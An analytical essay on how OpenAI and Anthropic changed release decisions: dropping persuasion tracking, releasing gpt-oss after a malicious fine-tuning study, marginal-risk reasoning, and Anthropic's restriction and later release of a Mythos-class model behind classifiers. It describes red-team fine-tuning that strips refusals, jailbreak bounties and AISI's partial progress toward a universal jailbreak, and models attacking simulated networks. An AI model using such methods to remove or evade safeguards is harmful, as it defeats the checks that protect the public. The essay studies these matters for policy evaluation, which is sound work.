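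The new framework requires OpenAI to reassess an existing model if a significant change in how it is deployed makes the earlier assessment out of date. Moving deep research to an API seems to be such a change for persuasion, since the card had relied on the low rate limits of the ChatGPT version. But by June a new assessment under the framework would have covered only weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, not persuasion.

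This does not show that OpenAI dropped persuasion in order to sell deep research. The February rating was Medium, and the old rules allowed OpenAI to deploy a model with that rating, including through an API. The timing fits the full o3 model better, because OpenAI released it right after publishing the new framework. In the framework, OpenAI also said that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace. A test that requires thousands of human judgments is an obvious one to drop, whether or not the danger has shrunk.

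A company could also plausibly need four months to turn an expensive new agent into something developers can use. OpenAI widened access within ChatGPT in steps over the same period, and by April the lighter model had let it raise the limit for Pro subscribers from 100 requests a month to 250. A shortage of computing power could explain the whole delay. If so, OpenAI never withheld the model as too dangerous, and the API release was not a reversal.

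The clearer reversal is of the release condition. Until April 2025, OpenAI was committed to not deploying any model that it rated High for persuasion after adding safeguards. Suppose that a later model had scored Medium in three categories and High in persuasion. Under the old rules OpenAI would have had to keep it back or make it safer. Under the new ones it could release the same model unchanged, because nobody had to produce the fourth score. (The same framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in some cases when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.)

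Google's 2023 plan to "recalibrate" also loosened a standard, but a company that accepts more risk can still measure it. When a company stops tracking a risk, outsiders may lose the figures they need to judge whether it has grown. OpenAI at least announced the change, which let critics object within a day.

### What a 2026 study adds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026, reports that AI changed people's attitudes more than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). Another experiment compared AI with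 professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. To find out how the AI had obtained donations, the researchers asked people to rate their conversation partner on 14 items, covering tactics such as stirring emotions and making people expect to regret not giving.

This is much better evidence of persuasive ability than OpenAI had in 2025. The targets were people, the outcomes included money, and the human competitors persuaded others for a living. However, the conversations were in text, which suits a language model and prevents canvassers from using their voices and facial expressions. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist has to get strangers' attention. And persuading someone to donate to charity is much less serious than causing the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

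The study cannot show that selling deep research through an API in June 2025 was a mistake. It came a year later and examined short conversations, whereas deep research took many minutes to produce a long report. Even a direct test of deep research in 2026 would not settle whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable given what it knew in 2025.

The study weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure before release. Experimenters can give a model to a few thousand volunteers and compare it with skilled people, although that won't capture a campaign lasting months. The study also supports Bogen's concern, since AI beat professional persuaders within about a year of OpenAI deciding to stop tracking the ability. OpenAI could have stopped treating persuasion as a bar to release and still committed to publishing a score for each new model. MakeMePay is automated, so running it again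 would have taken little effort, and even a flawed test can show a trend if a company keeps using it.

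## gpt-oss: open weights justified by what rivals had released

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In the years between, OpenAI had argued that an API was safer than open weights because the company could cut off people who abused a model. That was still true in 2025, but by then Chinese companies were releasing the weights of strong models. OpenAI argued that one more would add little danger, and it backed the argument with an unusually demanding test.

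OpenAI reversed its practice of withholding model weights when it released gpt-oss, although the models themselves were new and had not previously been withheld. The reasons for that practice go back to GPT-3.

### Why OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an API

OpenAI (2020) announced its API on 11 June 2020, offering access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In the same post, which it updated that September, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Few organisations other than big companies could have run such large models. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily through an API, which it felt was "inherently safer" than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

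The model's size explains why a small business would want an API, but not why OpenAI couldn't also publish the weights. The other two reasons, one commercial and one about safety, do require closed weights. Anyone with the weights could have sold access to GPT-3 in competition with OpenAI, or used it to write spam with nobody monitoring them. OpenAI stated both reasons, but since they supported the same decision, outsiders could not tell which one had settled it.

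The safety reason was credible. OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before launch, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it, and cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or astroturfing. OpenAI (2024) gave a stronger example in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency consulting on open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

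In the same comment, OpenAI wrote that a developer planning to publish weights should test what a malicious person could turn the model into, including by fine-tuning it. This was general advice, and OpenAI had not yet announced an open model of its own. When it released gpt-oss sixteen months later, outsiders could check whether it had followed that advice.

### DeepSeek and "the wrong side of history"

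In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasoned well and reportedly cost much less than its American competitors. On 31 January Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders answered questions on Reddit. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, a user asked whether the company would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research". Altman said that they were discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't OpenAI's highest priority, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also reported. He predicted, when asked about DeepSeek, that OpenAI would keep making better models but with "less of a lead" than before.

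He did not mention danger in his reply about openness. If misuse had been the main reason for keeping weights closed, one might expect him to explain why it now worried him less. But he was informally answering a question that also covered research papers, so the omission only hints that misuse was not the main reason.

Altman was more explicit after the release, telling reporters at a dinner in August that without an OpenAI model the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open-source models". This was not the only factor in the decision, he said, but it "loomed large", according to Fortune (2025). By 2025, OpenAI also had the reasons for publishing weights that its 2024 comment had attributed to other companies, including brand, recruiting and attracting developers who build on the company's technology.

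So OpenAI's motive for publishing *some* open model was largely competitive, and Altman hardly hid it. That doesn't settle whether this particular model was safe to publish, or whether OpenAI would have held it back if the tests had gone badly.

### The delays

OpenAI first planned to release the model in June. Altman postponed it, saying that the company had come across "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*, 2025). On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, said that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it later (The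 Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

OpenAI released the model about three weeks after the July date. The delay was a small sacrifice because OpenAI was going to give the model away, though each week also left developers building on Chinese models. Altman did not name the outstanding tests, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether three weeks was a long or short time to complete them.

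In June, OpenAI could have blamed the delay on safety with no downside, but Altman boasted about a research result instead. That makes the July explanation a little easier to believe.

### What the risk study measured

Users can train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Checking whether a new model refuses them, as developers commonly do, is therefore a poor guide to what happens after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how a team at OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before its release, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

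The team imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants. By rewarding compliance with unsafe requests, they brought the refusal rate close to zero without damaging the model's general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on hacking, with 264 puzzles from security competitions.

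They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release. A model rated High in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also compared the biology results with those of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

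| Test of the maliciously trained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Biology: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Biology: long written answers | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Biology: troubleshooting experts' own unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
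| Biology: four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1; no results for the other two |
| Hacking: professional-level puzzles | Lower | No comparison |
| Hacking: simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | No comparison |

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands and dropped promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. The training helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing.

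Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model remained below o3 on average, and that publishing it might add a small amount to what open models could already do in biology without substantially advancing the frontier. The results with SecureBio were slightly less reassuring, since they put the two models about level. A model level with o3 was still below High, but perhaps not far below. By mid-July OpenAI was treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

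OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High in either field. Three groups of outside experts also reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. But OpenAI's own staff designed the study, ran most of it and interpreted the results, and their employer wanted to release the model.

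Some of what the team published was unhelpful to OpenAI, their employer. The company had roughly halved the biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. When the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data had not been filtered this way, they found no sign that the filtering had made gpt-oss worse at biology. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), lists the filtering of harmful data among the safety measures but does not mention this result.

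### How good the comparison was

After a rival's launch, a developer can easily claim that its own release adds little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people can already do. When OpenAI published the medium-sized GPT-2 in May 2019, it said that many others could build an equivalent, but it did not test one for comparison. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published scores from running the same tests on its own model and on models that rivals had already released.

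OpenAI also avoided an obviously unfair comparison by counting only open-weight models that people could already download. It used the closed o3 as a measure of ability and did not claim that attackers had as much freedom with o3 as they would have with gpt-oss.

The study probably exaggerates the added risk, because the team trained its own model to be dangerous but tested the Chinese models without doing the same to them. A determined attacker could have trained those models too, so the true gap may have been smaller than the difference in scores.

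The comparison may also understate the added risk in other ways. According to the model card, on most tests "one or more" existing open models came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss. Which model came close varied by test. Kimi K2 was about level on one, and DeepSeek R1 came close on another. An attacker can switch between models, so the comparison is fair up to a point, but one model that does everything is more convenient than several that each do part of it. gpt-oss was also clearly ahead on the test built from experts' unpublished protocols, where a model could not simply have read the answers online.

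The scores also don't measure the cost of running the model. OpenAI advertised that gpt-oss-120b would run on a single 80-gigabyte processor, and the smaller version on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that scores the same as its rivals can still add risk if many more people can afford to use it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of running or fine-tuning might matter, but they did not measure it.

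OpenAI had an incentive to make the same model look better than its rivals to customers but no more capable than them to safety reviewers. The launch announcement says that the models "push the frontier of open-weight reasoning models". *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company declined to publish performance comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen, although its safety team had compared gpt-oss with both in biology. Both descriptions of the model can be accurate, because a model may reason unusually well for its size and still know no more biology than a larger one. But OpenAI's incentive is a reason to read both with caution.

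Goldman reported that OpenAI's best models remained secret, and that the analyst Dylan Patel thought OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss only from publicly known components, which let it release something useful without leaking intellectual property. Keeping the rest of its work private protected OpenAI's business at least as well as it protected the public. The same is true of GPT-3. By August 2025 free models had far surpassed it, so OpenAI's old worry about misuse no longer gave it much reason to keep those weights private, yet it had not published them. It may simply have seen no point in publishing an obsolete model.

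Even so, this release was better supported than the release of the full GPT-2 or the loosening of DALL·E 2's restrictions. OpenAI said in 2024 what a test of open weights should include, and in 2025 it ran that test and showed the results. Competition explains why OpenAI wanted an open model, and the study gave it reasonable grounds to think the release would do little extra harm. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether a worse result would have stopped the release. Under OpenAI's own rules it should have, because a model rated High needs safeguards that users cannot remove, and open weights allow almost none.

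### The clause on rivals' releases

Those rules contain an exception. In the section of its April 2025 framework headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another leading developer released a system with High or Critical capability in one of the tracked areas, without safeguards comparable to its own. If OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, it might lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on these conditions:

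- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI did not need the exception for gpt-oss because it had judged the model below High. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others had already criticized the exception in April, according to Fortune (2025).

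The condition about staying more protective is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 30% and still satisfy the condition. If the rival publishes the model's weights, users can remove its safeguards altogether, and almost anything OpenAI does will be more protective.

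So the main constraint is the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses by estimating the marginal risk of its own product. The company's leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. That makes the requirement to announce the change valuable, since critics can at least demand the evidence. A developer that only wanted permission to follow its competitors would have had little reason to promise an announcement.

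Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause dangerous development. It argued that a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it stopped alone.

The exception in OpenAI's framework depends on something a rival has already done, which outsiders can check, while Anthropic's reasoning depends on rivals continuing to develop AI, which they nearly always do. OpenAI argues that weaker safeguards might add little harm once an equally dangerous product is available, and a study like the one on gpt-oss could test that. Anthropic's argument is about its own usefulness in a dangerous industry. A biology benchmark can't test that argument, because it could be right even if the next model added a lot of risk.

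### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to arguing from marginal risk is that small additions compound. Suppose the risk from open models starts at 100, and ten developers in turn each release a model that raises it by 5%. The first release brings the risk to 105, the second to about 110, and the tenth to about 163. Every developer could still truthfully report that its own model added only 5%.

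The developers might not notice the 5% increase. Some of the tests on gpt-oss had margins of error several percentage points wide. With such tests, ten developers could each honestly report no clear difference from existing models, and together raise the risk by more than half.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves, writing that developers of open models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could otherwise reach High or Critical without any single large step. Their own model contributes to the problem, since its maliciously trained version was generally the most capable open model in their biology tests. The next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss and find that the new model also adds only a little risk.

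One reply is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Later models are not part of that baseline, however widely available they are. In the example, a fixed limit of 120 would allow the first three releases but stop the fourth, which would bring the total to about 122, even though it adds no larger a percentage than the others. OpenAI required gpt-oss both to be below High and to add little to existing open models. The objection is therefore much stronger against a developer that relies on marginal risk alone.

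The choice of baseline also affects which dangers companies monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks that a new model heightens, rather than cases where it is "merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If last year's AI models count as existing tools, a danger could grow slightly every year without ever qualifying for monitoring.

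The weak point of the fixed limit is the clause on rivals' releases. If a developer with no such limit publishes the fourth model anyway, the risk is then about 122, and OpenAI can argue that releasing an equivalent model would hardly change it. If that argument succeeds, the limit holds only until another developer crosses it.

Defenders of open release can also say that one company's restraint achieves little. If one of the ten developers drops out and the others carry on, the total falls only from 163 to 155. As with the image generators of 2022, this supports rules that bind every developer, but it does not make the accumulated risk acceptable.

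The most hopeful reply is that society's defences can improve between releases. If each release raises the risk by 5% and better defences then cut it by 5%, a starting risk of 100 falls to about 97.5 after ten rounds. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested defences such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and early access to new models for operators of critical infrastructure. It is uncertain whether defences will improve quickly enough. Wallace and colleagues thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that continuing to release them safely would probably require new methods as well as stronger defences.

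### Meta's move in the other direction

In 2025, while OpenAI was becoming more open, Meta said that safety might limit what it made open in future. Meta had set itself apart from OpenAI by letting developers download its models, and AFP's report on Altman's Reddit remarks, which Fortune carried, still grouped it with DeepSeek and Mistral for that reason.

This is roughly the pattern to expect if a company's statements about danger follow its business interests. OpenAI was losing developers to free models when it concluded that it could safely publish one. Meta had long gained attention and goodwill from giving models away, but a company that hopes to sell its best model has a reason to stop, and it looks better if it cites safety rather than revenue.

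The two positions are nonetheless compatible. OpenAI published a model it had judged to be below its danger threshold and kept its strongest ones closed. Meta was talking about models it had yet to release, which might be more dangerous than any it had already released. Two companies that cared only about safety could have started from opposite extremes and both ended up opening their weaker models and keeping their stronger ones closed.

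Meta's statement was also too vague to test when it was made, because saying that safety might limit openness did not commit the company to anything. The models it later kept closed would be better evidence. If Meta published tests showing that a model could give dangerous help after malicious fine-tuning, and that no open model could already give the same help, its safety explanation would be credible. The commercial explanation would be more likely if the model it closed was no more dangerous than those its rivals were releasing openly.

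## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: two months from restriction to general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it because of its hacking skills. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic had said in April what it would need before a general release, so outsiders can compare the June launch with that condition. They can also compare its warning about the model's hacking skills with independent tests.

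### What Anthropic claimed in April

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers who would not deploy them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

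Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By early June the project had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

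In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic attributed its decision to withhold the model "largely" to the model's hacking abilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's site, called the model's skill at building exploits "one of our primary motivations" for withholding it. Anthropic may also have had other reasons.

A footnote in the System Card adds that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's formal safety rules. The restriction is somewhat better evidence of concern because the company could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone without breaking those rules. But since the policy did not require the restriction, outsiders also had no written standard for lifting it, apart from what Anthropic had put in its announcement.

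That announcement contained something like a release condition. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it hoped eventually to offer models of that class to all its users. First it needed to "make progress" on safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it would test on a less dangerous Opus model. In June, Anthropic restated the condition as having safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". This is stricter than the April wording, since a company can make progress on safeguards that still aren't reliable. Neither version included a numerical threshold or named anyone outside the company who would decide whether Anthropic had met the condition.

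### What it released in June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. Fable 5, which is for the public, has classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Mythos 5 does not have the hacking safeguards. It went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

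Anthropic had said in April that it would build new safeguards, so it had already told people to expect a release with them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) still presented the release as a turnaround, in which Anthropic went from treating the model as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to selling a public version. Only the speed was surprising, since the two announcements were 63 days apart.

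This was a partial reversal by the definition used for the earlier cases. The public never got Mythos Preview, but Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to it or somewhat stronger, and said that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't intervene. The public therefore got most of what Anthropic had withheld, apart from the abilities it had called dangerous. Anthropic maintained its hazard claim, repeating in June that people could use Fable 5 without safeguards to cause serious damage. In October it was still vetting security professionals before giving them fuller access.

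Fable 5 still has the dangerous abilities. Only the classifiers and some training to refuse dangerous requests keep them from the public. If these safeguards work, Anthropic released a safer product than the one it withheld, but if somebody can get past them at will, it released the same product under a new name.

### How dangerous the withheld model was

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had completed the takeover, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

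The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. This claim is narrower than Anthropic's, but many real organisations have poorly defended systems.

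OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI ran the same tests on it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first results. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published updated figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
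| Expert-level hacking puzzles, first comparison | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 32-step network attack, first results | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 32-step network attack, updated results | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| A second simulated network, updated results | 3 of 10 (newer version) | 0 of 10 |

The two models look about equal on the first results, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported them that way. The updated results favour Mythos Preview, but ten attempts per model is a small sample. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a given model would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time.

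*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on more evidence, combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the recent trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, people had thought the two models equal because some early comparisons used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests.

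Finding vulnerabilities is a different skill, and the evidence for a leap there is weaker. Across 21 organisations, many of them large software companies, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

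### The test with small models

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's claim came from AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had presented a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD as one of the model's main discoveries. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE showed the function containing the flaw to eight small or cheap models, and all eight found it. One was OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

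AISLE's task was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. AISLE had already picked out the faulty part of the operating system's vast codebase, explained where its inputs came from and asked whether it was secure. When Semgrep, another security company, gave models the whole file, they did not find the flaw. Fort acknowledged that the test did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

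A follow-up made the result look even weaker. A reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the corrected version of the code. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18. Three of the six models flagged both versions every time, so their answers did not distinguish the faulty code from the corrected code.

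As with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text, false alarms could far outnumber real flaws. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them faulty, a model with those error rates would report 10 real flaws and 6,660 false ones, and someone would have to check them all. The real number of false alarms might be much lower, because ordinary code would probably set off fewer of them than freshly repaired functions. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

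AISLE's results were mixed on a harder flaw, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. When shown the code, only one of eight models, the larger gpt-oss, worked out the whole flaw, and another described the code as robust. Fort's conclusion that small models can do much of the analysis is reasonable if something else has already narrowed the search. He also accepted that Mythos Preview was more inventive at turning a flaw into a working attack, the ability that most worried Cheng and colleagues.

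Each company has an interest in its own result. Anthropic profits if people think its model is uniquely powerful. AISLE sells a system that can run on many models, so it benefits if customers believe Fort's argument that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells tools for scanning code, so it benefits if a model can't find every vulnerability in a file just by reading it. AISI sells no product, although it depends on developers for early access to their models. Its results therefore deserve the most weight, along with Epoch AI's survey.

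On this evidence, Anthropic's warning was right about building exploits but perhaps overstated about finding vulnerabilities. The ability to build exploits is enough to support the hazard claim, because attackers already know of many flaws that organisations have been slow to fix. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw, though the measurement was Anthropic's own.

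### Did Anthropic release Fable 5 because of GPT-5.5?

If competition explains the release, the pressure began on 23 April, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became available. Until then, only Anthropic had a model that could finish AISI's network attack. Once customers could buy something close to it from OpenAI, Anthropic risked losing them with each further week it withheld its own model.

Anthropic waited another 47 days. A company using danger as a pretext would probably have released a finished product sooner. But Fable 5 may not have been finished. It is a newer model than Mythos Preview and costs less than half as much to use, so Anthropic may have spent part of the wait on engineering it would have done anyway.

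In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that in the month before launch it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the hacking safeguards. That month began about two weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Anthropic may have been alarmed by its rival, or it may simply have wanted to meet its release condition. It said in its launch post that it made the safeguards overly broad so that it could release the model sooner.

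Anthropic's launch post does not argue, as it could have, that GPT-5.5 had lowered the marginal risk of releasing a Mythos-class model. That argument would have been awkward for a company advertising Mythos 5 as the strongest hacking model in the world. If Epoch AI is right about the gap, the argument would also have been only partly true, because an unprotected Fable 5 would still have given attackers something that GPT-5.5 did not.

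In April, Anthropic had also predicted that other developers would catch up. It described its restriction as a head start for defenders, which loses much of its value once attackers can get similar help elsewhere. GPT-5.5's arrival therefore gave Anthropic a reason to end the restriction whether or not it had been sincere about the purpose. Most likely, the safeguards were a real condition for release, and GPT-5.5 made Anthropic hurry to meet it.

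### The shortage of computing power

Another explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and cited danger because it was a more flattering reason. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and press reports suggested that this was why the launch was restricted. Amodei denied it. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and investment, and Amodei had an obvious reason to deny the charge, so neither statement is much evidence on its own.

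Anthropic's launch post shows that capacity was tight in June. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost for only two weeks, after which Anthropic planned to charge them by usage until it had "sufficient capacity" to put the model back in their plans. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing's members $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written once their credits ran out, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Prices don't directly reveal running costs, but the 60% lower price suggests that Fable 5 was cheaper to run, and so easier to offer to the public.

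However, a company that is short of computing capacity can raise its price or limit each customer's use, as Anthropic did in June. It doesn't need to restrict what people use the model for. Glasswing's terms allowed members to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of access. If it had only wanted to make the most of scarce computers, it could have sold that access to banks and software companies for any work they liked.

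The shortage makes the restriction a smaller sacrifice. If the public would have spent $500 million on Mythos Preview in those two months, but Anthropic could have served only a fifth of the demand, withholding the model would have cost it at most $100 million in revenue, minus whatever the same computers earned by running its other models. Anthropic has not published the figures outsiders would need to calculate the real amount.

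### Publicity and the stock-market listing

The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* mentions sceptics who regard Anthropic's emphasis on safety as marketing, a charge Altman had made in April. The restricted launch brought Anthropic attention, but the company did not choose when the public first heard about the model. Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

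Two outside testers, AISI and Epoch AI, did not find Mythos Preview much less capable than Anthropic had described, at least at building exploits. Their results are evidence against the claim that Anthropic exaggerated, but Anthropic may still have enjoyed the attention, since a true warning can also be good advertising. Willison, an independent developer who wanted access to the model but had none, thought the security risks were credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

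Financial motives are more directly relevant to the June release. Nolan reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. Investors would presumably want the company's best model on sale, but they would also be unhappy if criminals used it to attack a hospital before the shares began trading. The listing therefore gave Anthropic reason both to launch soon and to make sure that the safeguards worked.

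### Whether the safeguards met the condition

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic published far more to support its decision than OpenAI did when it loosened its rules for DALL·E 2 in 2022, though some of the figures are less relevant than they appear.

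The most widely reported figure is that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8. It measures how often the safeguards inconvenience people, which is useful to a customer deciding whether to pay for Fable 5. It is not evidence that the safeguards work, because it could be the same whether the classifiers caught every attacker or none. The low flag rate that OpenAI reported for DALL·E 2 has the same limitation.

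In tests of hacking ability, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests tried to evade them. An outside partner that Anthropic did not name sent the model harmful requests, both directly and with 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. These results show that the safeguards stop people who make no special effort to get around them or who use publicly known techniques.

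A determined attacker would look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty to search for one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Suppose that each hour of skilled work has the same small chance of success. If a universal jailbreak takes 300 hours to find on average, the testers had only about a 4% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. That chance rises to 37% if the average is 1,000 hours, and to 82% if it is 5,000. The result is therefore good evidence that no easy universal jailbreak existed, but it can't rule out one that takes a thousand hours to find. Many attackers together could put in more time than that, since 500 people working ten hours each would total 5,000 hours.

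Anthropic reported a warning sign from AISI, which had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing. AISI's staff are unusually skilled, so a typical criminal would have taken longer, but a hostile government could employ equally skilled people and give them more time. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this in the launch post, where it could only weaken the case for the launch.

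Anthropic also wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it could notice and stop an attacker before the technique spread. That aim is sensible but hard to reconcile with safeguards that "reliably prevent misuse". It also depends on monitoring, and Anthropic gave no figures for how quickly its staff detect an attack. It began keeping all business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect attacks. It later described this as costly, presumably because some customers object to having their data stored.

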